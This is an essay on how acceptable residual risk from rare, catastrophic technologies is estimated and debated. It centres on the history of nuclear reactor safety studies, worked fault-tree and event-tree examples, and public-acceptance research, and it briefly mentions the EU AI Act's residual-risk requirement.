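# How societies decide what residual risk is acceptable from low-probability, high-consequence technologies

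## What residual risk means and how it is estimated

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safety measures are in place. Dams, airliners and nuclear power stations all have some chance of failing, however well they are built. Usually this risk is small and familiar, and nobody argues about it. It becomes a public question when an accident is very unlikely but could kill thousands of people, because a society cannot run the technology for a few centuries to measure its accident rate before deciding whether to use it.

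The longest record of estimating and debating residual risk comes from nuclear power. Engineers have been estimating the danger of a severe reactor accident since the 1950s. Governments, courts and people living near the plants have argued about whether the estimated risk was low enough, and whether an estimate could settle the matter at all. The argument has since extended to artificial intelligence (AI). Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not fully settle how to decide what is acceptable.

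In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harmful event with the severity of the harm. Designers list what could go wrong, add barriers against it, estimate how often the barriers will fail, and compare the remaining, or residual, risk with a threshold. For a catastrophic failure in flight, the threshold is a probability below one in a billion per flight hour (Motet and Bieder, *The Illusion of Risk Control*, 2017), so an aircraft that meets it can still crash.

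Individual risk is the yearly chance that one particular person dies from the hazard. Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* lists a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000 for death from all accidents and about 1 in 7,000 for death in a motor vehicle. Societal risk is the chance of one event that harms many people at once. A site can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year would kill everyone within a mile of a plant. Each neighbour faces the same individual risk whether there are 100 neighbours or 100,000, but the accident would kill a thousand times as many people at the more crowded site.

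### Why no design reaches zero

In *The future role of risk assessment in nuclear safety*, Niehaus, who headed the risk assessment section at the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1980s, uses a bridge to explain the older way of designing for safety. The engineer makes certain beams twice as strong as mechanics alone would require, and trusts the margin to cover poor steel, bad welds and some unforeseen loads. The design must cope with every event the engineer considers probable, but it does not explicitly account for improbable ones. A bridge that follows all the rules is safe in the ordinary sense but may still fall down, and statistics on similar bridges give a rough idea of how often this happens.

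Adding more steel or another backup system lowers the chance further but costs money. Each backup also has some probability of failing, and multiplying these probabilities never gives zero.

Designers can only guard against causes they have thought of. Motet and Bieder argue that in a complex system, the list of circumstances that might lead to an accident is endless. Van Lier and colleagues' example of a playground shows the problem on a small scale. Builders can lower the climbing frame and soften the ground, but children will still fall. As temperatures rise, children have also burned themselves on hot equipment, which softer ground does not prevent.

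### A small probabilistic risk assessment

Analysts have no long record of reactor accidents to consult, so they estimate accident frequency by combining the probabilities of equipment failures, human errors and outside events. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, came to prominence with the American Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards as a watershed. Johnson, who does this work for new reactor designs, sets out four steps: defining the end states that matter, identifying the events that could start an accident, drawing the event trees and fault trees, and putting in the numbers.

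A hypothetical reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel. The end state to avoid is a core melt. The initiating event is a loss of grid power, which happens once in ten years. The reactor has two backup diesel generators, A and B, and either one can run the cooling pumps alone.

A fault tree gives the probability that a generator fails when the plant needs it. The analyst starts from the failure and works back to its possible causes. Suppose these are a flat starting battery (4 in 1,000), a valve that a technician left shut (3 in 1,000), a broken fuel pump (2 in 1,000) and bad fuel oil (1 in 1,000). Any one of them is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are this small, and gets 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.

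An event tree runs the other way, forward from the loss of grid power. It forks at each safety system into success and failure, and the probabilities at each fork add up to one. To find how often a path occurs, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of grid loss by the probability of each branch along the path. For the path on which both generators fail, this gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one core melt in 100,000 years.

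That multiplication holds only if the generators fail independently, but in this plant they share a fuel tank, so bad oil stops both. The chance that both fail is 0.001 from bad oil plus 0.009 × 0.009 from all other causes, or about 0.00108. Multiplying by the 0.1 for loss of grid power gives roughly one core melt in 9,000 years. The estimated frequency is now about eleven times higher, although no part has become less reliable.

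| What happens after grid power fails | Yearly frequency if failures are independent | Yearly frequency with the shared tank |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A starts | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| A fails, B starts | 0.00099 | 0.00089 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines it as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single shared cause, and lists bad fuel oil in emergency diesels as an example. A shared manufacturer or maintenance routine can also be the cause. Common-cause failure also affects which equipment is worth buying. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the core melt frequency a hundredfold. If it draws on the shared tank, it cuts the frequency by less than a tenth, whereas a separate tank for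 B would bring the frequency back to one in 100,000 years.

Analysts of real plants allow for shared failures. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* describes one of the most widely adopted approaches, which takes the ratio of shared to independent failures from operating experience. According to the NRC glossary, however, the operating records do not always show why a diesel generator failed, though they usually show whether it failed to start or failed to keep running.

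A full assessment also covers much more than two generators, including fires, floods, earthquakes, operators' mistakes, and equipment such as steam-driven pumps that can cool a reactor for a while without mains or diesel power. It then traces the accident from damage in the core to a release from the containment building to the radiation dose that people nearby receive.

Niehaus considered the search for the main contributors to risk the most important use of probabilistic risk assessment. The German Risk Study, an assessment of reactors in West Germany, identified about 40 possible design changes that would reduce risk and attributed more than 60 percent of the estimated core melts to human failure. Niehaus was much more cautious about the absolute figures. The study's 90 percent confidence bands spanned a factor of nearly 1,000, and estimates from different studies differed by even more.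 The bands also cannot account for accidents that nobody anticipated.

### From one reactor to a fleet

An accident that is rare at any one reactor is more frequent across a whole fleet. If the core melt frequency is one in 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year, then a fleet of 400 reactors, roughly the size of the world's, accumulates 400 reactor-years every calendar year and would have a core melt about once every 50 years.

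Someone who lives beside one of these plants for 50 years has about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing its core melt. Over the same period, the chance of at least one core melt somewhere in the world is about 63 percent. Both figures come from the same estimate, so an engineer can call the accident remote while a minister expects to deal with one.

The expected time between core melts depends heavily on the rate assumed for each reactor. Johnson gives about 1 in 100,000 a year as a typical estimate for American reactors, which would mean one melt every 250 years among 400 similar reactors. The American design goal is 1 in 10,000 a year, and 400 reactors that only just met it would have a melt every 25 years. Niehaus instead used the historical record of one partial core melt, at Three Mile Island, in 1,500 reactor-years. That is about 7 in 10,000 a year, or a melt every three or four years among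 400 reactors. He warned that a single accident is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

The fleet sum also assumes that reactors are alike and fail independently, but one earthquake can strike every reactor on a site. It counts melted cores rather than casualties.

### Large accidents and small ones

A core melt may hurt nobody outside the plant or thousands of people, depending on the weather and whether the containment holds. Analysts show this range with a frequency-consequence curve, which plots a number of deaths on the horizontal axis against how often per year accidents kill at least that many people. Every point includes all larger accidents, so the curve can never rise from left to right.

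A plant might have two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and one that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. A curve of the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people would be just above 1 in 1,000 at 10 deaths, then drop to 1 in 100,000 and stay there until it ends at 1,000 deaths. Each accident contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year (deaths multiplied by frequency), so the curve shows a difference between them that the average does not.

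People have long disagreed about whether decisions should consider the probability and consequences of an accident separately. A thousand accidents that kill one person each have the same death toll as one accident that kills a thousand. Safer technology tends to replace frequent small accidents with rare large ones. Niehaus shows that the average risk per passenger-kilometre in aviation fell over the years while the potential death toll of a single crash grew.

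In the 1970s, nuclear engineers began to argue that society fears a single large accident more than its death toll warrants. When researchers asked people directly, most studies found the reverse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed these studies in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. In one, 222 people compared a single accident killing 25 to 30 people on the London Underground with separate accidents killing the same number in total. Only 20 percent thought the single accident was worse, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. But a group of 22 senior French officials showed strong aversion to large accidents, as did respondents in a survey about energy that included nuclear accidents.

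Fairness explains some of this. In another experiment, 53 participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners and nothing to the southerners. Either way the expected number of deaths was 10, though equal doses made a very high toll slightly more likely. All but one participant chose equal doses. They seem to have cared more about not giving the southerners worse odds than about the risk of many people dying at once.

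These surveys are weak evidence about true catastrophes because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich also report an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people. The expected loss is 200 lives, the same as if 200 people were certain to die. Sunstein holds that the destruction of most of a country's population is far more than a million times as bad for society as the loss of 200 people, so a government should give the catastrophe extra weight. A survey in which people are indifferent to large numbers does not refute this argument, because it is about what governments ought to do.

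People may also care how uncertain the estimates are. Niehaus compares a design whose worst accident would affect 100 people with one whose worst accident might affect 10 or 1,000, with the same average. He expected most people to choose the design with the known outcome, but Rheinberger and Treich cite experiments in which people facing unlikely losses tended to prefer the uncertain option.

### Size, acceptance and justification

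An event tree can show how large a risk is, but not whether people accept it or whether anyone is justified in imposing it on them. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, separates the last two questions. Social acceptance means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology. Ethical acceptability depends on reflection about the moral issues that the technology raises, such as who bears the danger and who benefits.

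A case from Louisiana shows why he wants both. A company invited communities to nominate sites for what it called a chemical facility, and communities did so. The facility was a uranium enrichment plant. The company had not explained the plant's radiological risks or offered a quantitative estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities farther from the proposed sites but not those closest to them. Communities had nominally accepted the project, but few people would call this informed consent.

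People may accept a risk that is unfair to them or to others, even when nothing has been hidden from them. Taebi considers a shared repository in which several countries would bury their nuclear waste. It could benefit later generations, because the countries could choose the best geology from a wider range of sites, and fewer repositories would leave fewer places for someone to dig into by mistake. But one country would have to take the others' waste. If a poor country agreed because it needed the money, its agreement would be real, but the bargain might still be unjust. Future generations, who would live with the waste longest, would have no say in the decision.

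None of this gives experts in ethics the right to decide alone. Taebi thinks their analyses suffer when they leave out the people at risk, who have a moral claim to be informed and often know local facts that outsiders miss. But he accepts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that a power station cannot require the consent of everyone affected, as surgery requires the patient's, because giving each person a veto would stop practically any engineering project. Some people will therefore carry a risk they would have refused.

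Scheer and Sonnberger argue that when people accept or refuse a technology, they are fundamentally responding to the actors and institutions behind it. If so, an operator could halve a reactor's core melt frequency without winning over anyone who distrusts the operator.

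## From worst cases to probabilities: reactor safety studies, 1957 to 1979

The first official American study of a reactor catastrophe estimated the deaths and damage but gave no reliable figure for the probability of one. Congress asked for it while preparing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what a reactor operator would owe after an accident and arranged insurance and compensation for the victims. The limit would make private investment in nuclear power more attractive, but legislators needed some idea of how much an accident might cost.

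Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did the calculations for the Atomic Energy Commission's report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. They assumed a reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts and the worst accident they thought possible, in which the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimated toll as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

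The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts about the likelihood of a major accident. It settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. When Congress asked for an update in 1964, the estimated worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

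The AEC hoped that a calculated probability would put this number in context. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million reactor-years to one in 10 quadrillion. Even the highest probability in that range was 200,000 times lower than the contractor's upper limit. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

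### The maximum credible accident

Without probabilities, the AEC had first relied on distance. A 1950 rule required an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. That comes to about 7 miles for the reactor in WASH-740 and 17 miles for one six times as powerful. Utilities wanted to build closer to their customers, and in the mid-1950s the AEC's safety advisers let two plants have smaller zones than the rule required because strong containment buildings would hold in any radioactivity.

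Guidelines of 1961 generalized this reasoning. The designer identified the "maximum credible accident", the worst that experts considered believable, and calculated the radiation dose it would give to people nearby. The plant was acceptable if the dose at the edge of the exclusion area stayed within 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. Any smaller accident would then fall within the same limits.

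According to Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical*, experts usually considered an accident credible if one broken part or one mistake could cause it. They might not if it required more than three or four independent failures at once. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the guidelines, conceded in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively or be sure of having examined every possibility.

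Counting failures is also a poor substitute for estimating their probabilities. Two independent failures that each happen one time in ten will coincide one time in a hundred, which is ten times as often as a single failure that happens one time in a thousand.

In 1966, reviewers of two large new plants realised that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke about how far the molten fuel would sink. Until then the AEC had relied on the containment to hold in any accident. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that defenders of nuclear power now had to argue that a disaster was possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe.

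### Farmer's line

In 1967 the British safety expert F. R. Farmer proposed replacing the single credible accident with a limit on the whole range of accidents. On a graph of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, he drew a line that no accident should cross. Designers would have to estimate the frequency of accidents, even those they had once dismissed as incredible, and show that each one fell below the line.

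An even trade-off would allow a release 100 times larger to happen a hundredth as often. Farmer drew his line so that large releases had to be rarer than this, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later surveys only partly supported this belief.

Farmer's method needed probabilities that engineers could agree on. A dispute about emergency shutdown, which began in 1969, showed how far apart their estimates were. Minor upsets, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system, force a reactor to shut down about once a year. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, thought that the shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 attempts, which would mean one failure a year among 1,000 reactors. General Electric, which made reactors, put the odds of failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Estimates from other experts in the United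 States, Canada and Britain ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

Epler had allowed for shared causes of failure such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, dismissed General Electric's figure as nonsense. During the dispute, the AEC's staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, though it would take generations of operation to find out whether any plant met it. No single type of accident was to contribute more than a tenth of that limit.

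### Häfele and the limits of experience

Häfele (1973), a physicist who had led reactor programmes in West Germany, thought that experience could never settle arguments about such numbers. *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, published in *Minerva* in July 1974, distinguished two sources of risk. Engineers may not fully understand the laws of nature that govern a device, which research can in principle correct. But they also never know all the conditions in which those laws operate. Newton's law covers every falling apple, but predicting the path of one apple requires measuring where it started and how it was moving. No one can measure everything about a reactor in this way, so some risk always remains.

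With most machines, engineers deal with the remaining uncertainty by trial and error. Häfele thought this unacceptable for reactors, because the consequences of an error were too large for a country, and perhaps even for the planet. Engineers can test pumps and control rods separately, but to combine the results they must assume they know how the parts affect one another. Testing a whole plant avoids that assumption but shows only that one plant worked at one place and time.

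Häfele concluded that residual risk belongs to a domain he called "hypotheticality", where experience can neither confirm nor refute claims. Checking an estimate of one accident in a million reactor-years would take 400 reactors thousands of years.

He found the same difficulty in a dispute about the radiation that power stations release in normal use. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two American critics, estimated that exposing a million people to one rem each would cause 120 cancers. If all 200 million Americans received the legal limit of 0.17 rem a year, that would mean about 4,000 extra cancers a year. The AEC then proposed a limit of 0.005 rem, which by the same arithmetic gives 120. But the experiments behind the calculation had used doses of about 50 rem, 10,000 times the new limit, and no experiment could establish whether 120 people would really fall ill at the lower dose.

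Häfele's solution was "embedding", his term for comparing a new risk with the risks of ordinary life. People receive about 0.12 rem a year from natural radiation, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains adds another 0.05 rem, ten times the proposed limit. The comparison shows that a dose at the limit is small, but not that a company may impose it on its neighbours, who chose neither that dose nor the natural one.

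Häfele did not expect the comparison to settle the matter, because he held that science could not answer questions of acceptability and that they concerned every citizen. He recommended formal public debate on the model of American licensing hearings, where deadlines and opponents forced engineers to be specific. He thought several rounds of such debate could take the place of trial and error. Although he advocated nuclear power and considered many of his opponents' claims wrong and even harmful, he argued that questions testing could not settle had to be negotiated.

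Goumri reads hypotheticality less generously, as a way to play down the danger so that the industry could grow. Häfele's article only partly fits this reading. He also wrote that public concern was not unfounded, and by his reasoning a promise of safety is as untestable as a warning. But the distinction between real and hypothetical accidents was useful to the industry. In 1975 the French reactor builder Framatome opposed any official study of accidents worse than those in its design rules, because it feared that these accidents would become design requirements.

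### The Reactor Safety Study

By then the AEC had decided to try to calculate the risk after all. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740, the AEC refused but promised him a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify leaving out the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act was also coming up for renewal, and in 1972 the AEC described the study as a basis for advice on extending or changing the Act, according to an NRC statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

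The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. About 60 people spent three years and four million dollars producing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team traced thousands of accident paths with event trees, and based their fault trees on data about equipment failures, operator errors and maintenance mistakes. They then combined the possible radioactive releases with weather records from reactor sites and census figures for the surrounding population. A computer calculated the harm for each of the resulting 140,000 combinations, allowing for people who would be evacuated in time.

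The team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant within a year or so. They put the chance of an accident with 10 or more such early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year, or about one core melt in 150. The chance of 1,000 or more was one in 100 million. The worst accident they calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a chance of about one in a billion.

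According to the summary, the true probabilities of these deaths could be up to five times higher or lower than estimated, and the numbers of deaths up to four times higher or lower. American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. That record fitted the estimated rate of core melts, but it fitted a rate ten times higher almost as well. Even at that higher rate, one core melt in 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 200 is about 90 percent.

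The estimated probability of a core melt surprised even the study team. AEC officials had long thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, but the August 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher. Most of the danger came from small pipe breaks, human errors and failures with a shared cause, and very little from the sudden large failures that had worried designers most. The estimated harm, however, was much lower than in WASH-740, because the team considered the full range of accidents instead of only the worst.

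### Reactors and meteorites

The executive summary, the part that most people read, compared 100 reactors with other hazards that could kill many people at once.

| Event in the United States | Average years between events with 100 or more deaths | Average years between events with 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 2 | 2,000 |
| Fire | 7 | 200 |
| Explosion | 16 | 120 |
| Hurricane | 5 | 25 |
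| Earthquake | 20 | 50 |
| Meteorite strike | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures for air crashes and hurricanes came largely from historical records, while those for reactors and meteorites were calculated, because neither had ever caused such a disaster. Printing them side by side made the calculated figures look as reliable as the historical ones.

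The comparison also covered only early deaths. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the charts would show fewer than 10 deaths. Another table in the summary listed 170 extra cancers a year from the same accident among about 10 million people, or about 5,000 cases if that rate lasted for 30 years. The team explained that it had no comparable figures for the delayed effects of other disasters, and that 170 cases would be hard to notice beside the 17,000 that normally occur in such a population. But this information came eight pages after the charts, which also left out injuries. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, lists 45,000 cases of radiation sickness among the study's worst-case results.

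Rasmussen's team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, and that a broader part of society should decide. But when the NRC published the study in October 1975, it said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and quoted its chairman calling the study a "soundly based and impressive work".

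Readers were divided much as they had been before. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation, had reported that his staff found some of the draft's calculations of harm optimistic but agreed that the risk was very low. Électricité de France, the French state power company, had previously put the chance of a core melt at one in a million. Its analysts noted that the American figure was far higher, but they called it extremely reasonable and adopted the conclusion that nuclear risk was lower than other risks.

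In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at Rasmussen's university, published a long critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. According to Goumri, the group called the summary partial and unfair. It also argued, based on early tests in Idaho, that emergency cooling would fail more often than Rasmussen's team had assumed.

### The Lewis committee

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) supported the method but criticised much of the Rasmussen team's use of it.

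The reviewers considered fault trees and event trees sound, and urged the NRC to use them more widely and move faster. They also thought the study gave the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. But they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". There was often too little data, and in places the team had used the wrong statistical methods. They were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

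Some of the errors had opposite effects. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which made reactors look safer than they were. But it had also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975, and this made reactors look more dangerous. The reviewers could not weigh one error against the other. Lewis agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were.

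The nuclear industry thought the study had probably overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute, put the most likely overstatement at a factor of 12. It agreed with the Lewis committee that the error bars were too narrow, and estimated that they were too narrow by a factor of 13. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist on the committee, was more sceptical than his colleagues, and doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

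Most of the comparisons would have held even with wider error bounds. If accidents with 1,000 early deaths were 50 times more likely than Rasmussen's team had calculated, they would happen once in 20,000 years among 100 reactors. That is still a tenth of the summary's frequency for air crashes of that size. Only the match with meteorites would disappear. The more serious objections concerned delayed cancers and unforeseen accidents, which wider bounds would not account for.

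The reviewers criticized the summary most severely, saying that it described the report poorly and did not make clear how serious accidents could be or how uncertain their probability was. They also found the full report so obscure that outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end. As a result, peer review had been inadequate, and the reviewers thought only peer review could give people confidence in a study of this size.

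On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. In a statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision, or compare nuclear risks with others without stating the uncertainty. Anyone who asked for the study would also receive the Lewis report. But the commission told its staff to keep using the study's method to compare designs and set priorities for research and inspection.

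### An engineering tool and a public reassurance

Lewis told the commission that the summary did not really summarize the report. He thought it had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should never have been attached. Wellock's account of the AEC's internal discussions, which draws on a notebook kept by staff member Tom Murley, supports this view.

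The AEC's general manager hoped that the study would "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, at first wanted no estimate of casualties. "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it," he said in January 1973. He gave way in May, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Rasmussen had hardly begun the fault trees. Four months later, with the work still unfinished, he told Congress that he expected the results to be fairly favourable to nuclear power. Ramey also had the comparison with everyday risks added, and that section grew into the executive summary.

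Saul Levine, who ran the project from day to day, instead wanted it to produce probabilities that could help regulators with problems they had failed to solve by judgement, such as the dispute over emergency shutdown. An alarming result is as useful for this purpose as a comforting one, because it shows where to spend money. A comparison with the risk from meteorites is not useful in this way, because engineers cannot use it to decide which valve to fix.

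An engineer ranking the weak points of a plant can accept large errors in the absolute risk figures, as long as they affect the alternatives about equally. But assuring the public that reactors are safer than aircraft requires accurate absolute figures, which were the ones the Lewis committee trusted least. By putting them at the front, the AEC and then the NRC invited people to judge the whole study by its least reliable results.

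If the summary had been franker, the NRC might have avoided the embarrassment of disowning it. But a franker summary probably would not have changed many minds, because critics disputed the calculations as well as the presentation, and public support for nuclear power fell throughout the decade. The NRC still uses the method in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

The attention to reassurance also distracted from the study's most useful finding, the importance of small leaks, minor upsets and human error. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had done too little about it. A minor upset, a small leak and human error combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island, which began ten weeks after the NRC disowned the summary.

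## Attempts to measure acceptable risk, 1969 to 1987

Rasmussen's team left it to society to decide whether the risk from reactors was acceptable. Chauncey Starr, who had run a company that built reactors before he became dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought society had in effect already decided. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, he tried to estimate what risks people accept from accident statistics for things they already do. Economists call this method revealed preference. For example, someone who pays more for a flat near the station shows how much they value a shorter walk. Starr hoped to learn from deaths in skiing or driving how people weigh danger against benefits.

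Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Starr's two assumptions: that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict future choices.

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. For voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing, he measured benefit by how much the average participant spent on the activity. For involuntary ones, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's income. He plotted benefit against risk and drew one line through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones.

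At the same level of benefit, Starr's line for voluntary risks was about 1,000 times higher than his line for involuntary ones, and he inferred that the public would accept roughly that much more risk from voluntary activities. On both lines, risk rose with roughly the cube of benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. About one American in 100 died of disease each year, or about one in a million per hour, and the risk of driving had settled slightly below that level.

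Starr wanted a standard for new technologies, including nuclear power. He counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts. If society had already balanced those deaths against the benefits of electricity, a nuclear station could be held to the same figure.

### Other lines through the same points

Starr attached caveats to these results, but others quoted them almost as laws of human behaviour, so Otway and Cohen refitted his data. They worked in Austria on a risk project for the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research institute.

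Otway and Cohen began with coal miners, whose accident rates had seemed to rise with the third power of their pay. Most of a miner's wage pays for the work and would be due even in a safe mine. They put this part at about $2.00 an hour and counted only the rest as payment for danger. If one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, with twice the accident rate, pays $3.15, the full wage is 26 percent higher, and 1.26 cubed is 2, as Starr's rule predicts. But the payment for danger has risen from $0.50 to $1.15, roughly doubling along with the risk. Large mines also tended to pay more than small ones although they had fewer accidents, so danger cannot have been the only thing determining pay.

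| Starr's data | Power of benefit in Starr's paper | Power in Otway and Cohen's refit | Effect of doubling the benefit, in the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' pay | 3 | about 1 | 2 times the risk |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times the risk |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | 64 times the risk |

The involuntary line had only four points: driving, commercial flights, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily, and Otway and Cohen left it out. Many people would call two of the other three, driving and flying, voluntary. The refitted lines also cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on where along the lines one measures it.

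Even the position of a single point on Starr's graph was uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of national output, by estimating what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries instead and got no more than about $100, though they did not claim that either figure was correct. Under Starr's third-power rule, a tenfold change in benefit goes with a thousandfold change in acceptable risk, which is also the gap between his voluntary and involuntary lines. Lowering an activity's estimated benefit from $1,000 to $100 could therefore move it from the involuntary line to the voluntary one.

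Otway and Cohen also doubted the comparison with disease. Americans used cars more as driving became safer, and Starr interpreted this as a judgement about risk. But disposable income, adjusted for inflation, grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

Better data would not have removed the deeper objections. Accident records show how many people died, but not what they knew about the danger or what else they could have done. A miner in a town with one employer and a surgeon who climbs mountains at weekends have both taken a risk, but only the surgeon could easily have avoided it. The statistics also count the deaths of people poisoned by a nearby factory, who never had a say, in the same way as the deaths of willing skiers. At best, Starr's method measures what Taebi calls social acceptance, which does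 not establish that a risk is ethically acceptable.

### Asking people directly

The Oregon psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people what risks they considered acceptable, a method known as expressed preference. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they questioned 76 members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who later repeated the procedure, describe it in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

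The list had 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of dying from each one, and others rated its benefit to society, including jobs and enjoyment. Both groups gave their lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether each activity's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Dividing the risk score by this factor gave the acceptable risk. If an activity scored 100 for risk and people wanted it four times safer, its acceptable risk was 25.

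Participants judged an activity too risky in half of all cases, judged its risk acceptable in 40 percent, and said it could be riskier in 10 percent. This cast doubt on Starr's assumption that society had accepted existing risks, because many of the League's members put up with risks that they thought someone should reduce.

The people surveyed by Fischhoff and colleagues tolerated somewhat more risk from activities with larger benefits, as Starr had suggested, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits, so benefit accounted for only about 18 and 10 percent of the variation in acceptable risk. As Starr had also found, people accepted more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. But they made the same allowance for risks that were familiar, controllable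 or well understood, so voluntariness was not the only characteristic that mattered.

### Dread and the unknown

The participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Six covered whether people took the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm would follow, how well the people exposed understood the risk, how well scientists understood it, how far skill could prevent the harm, and how new the risk was. The other three covered whether the hazard killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it inspired dread, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

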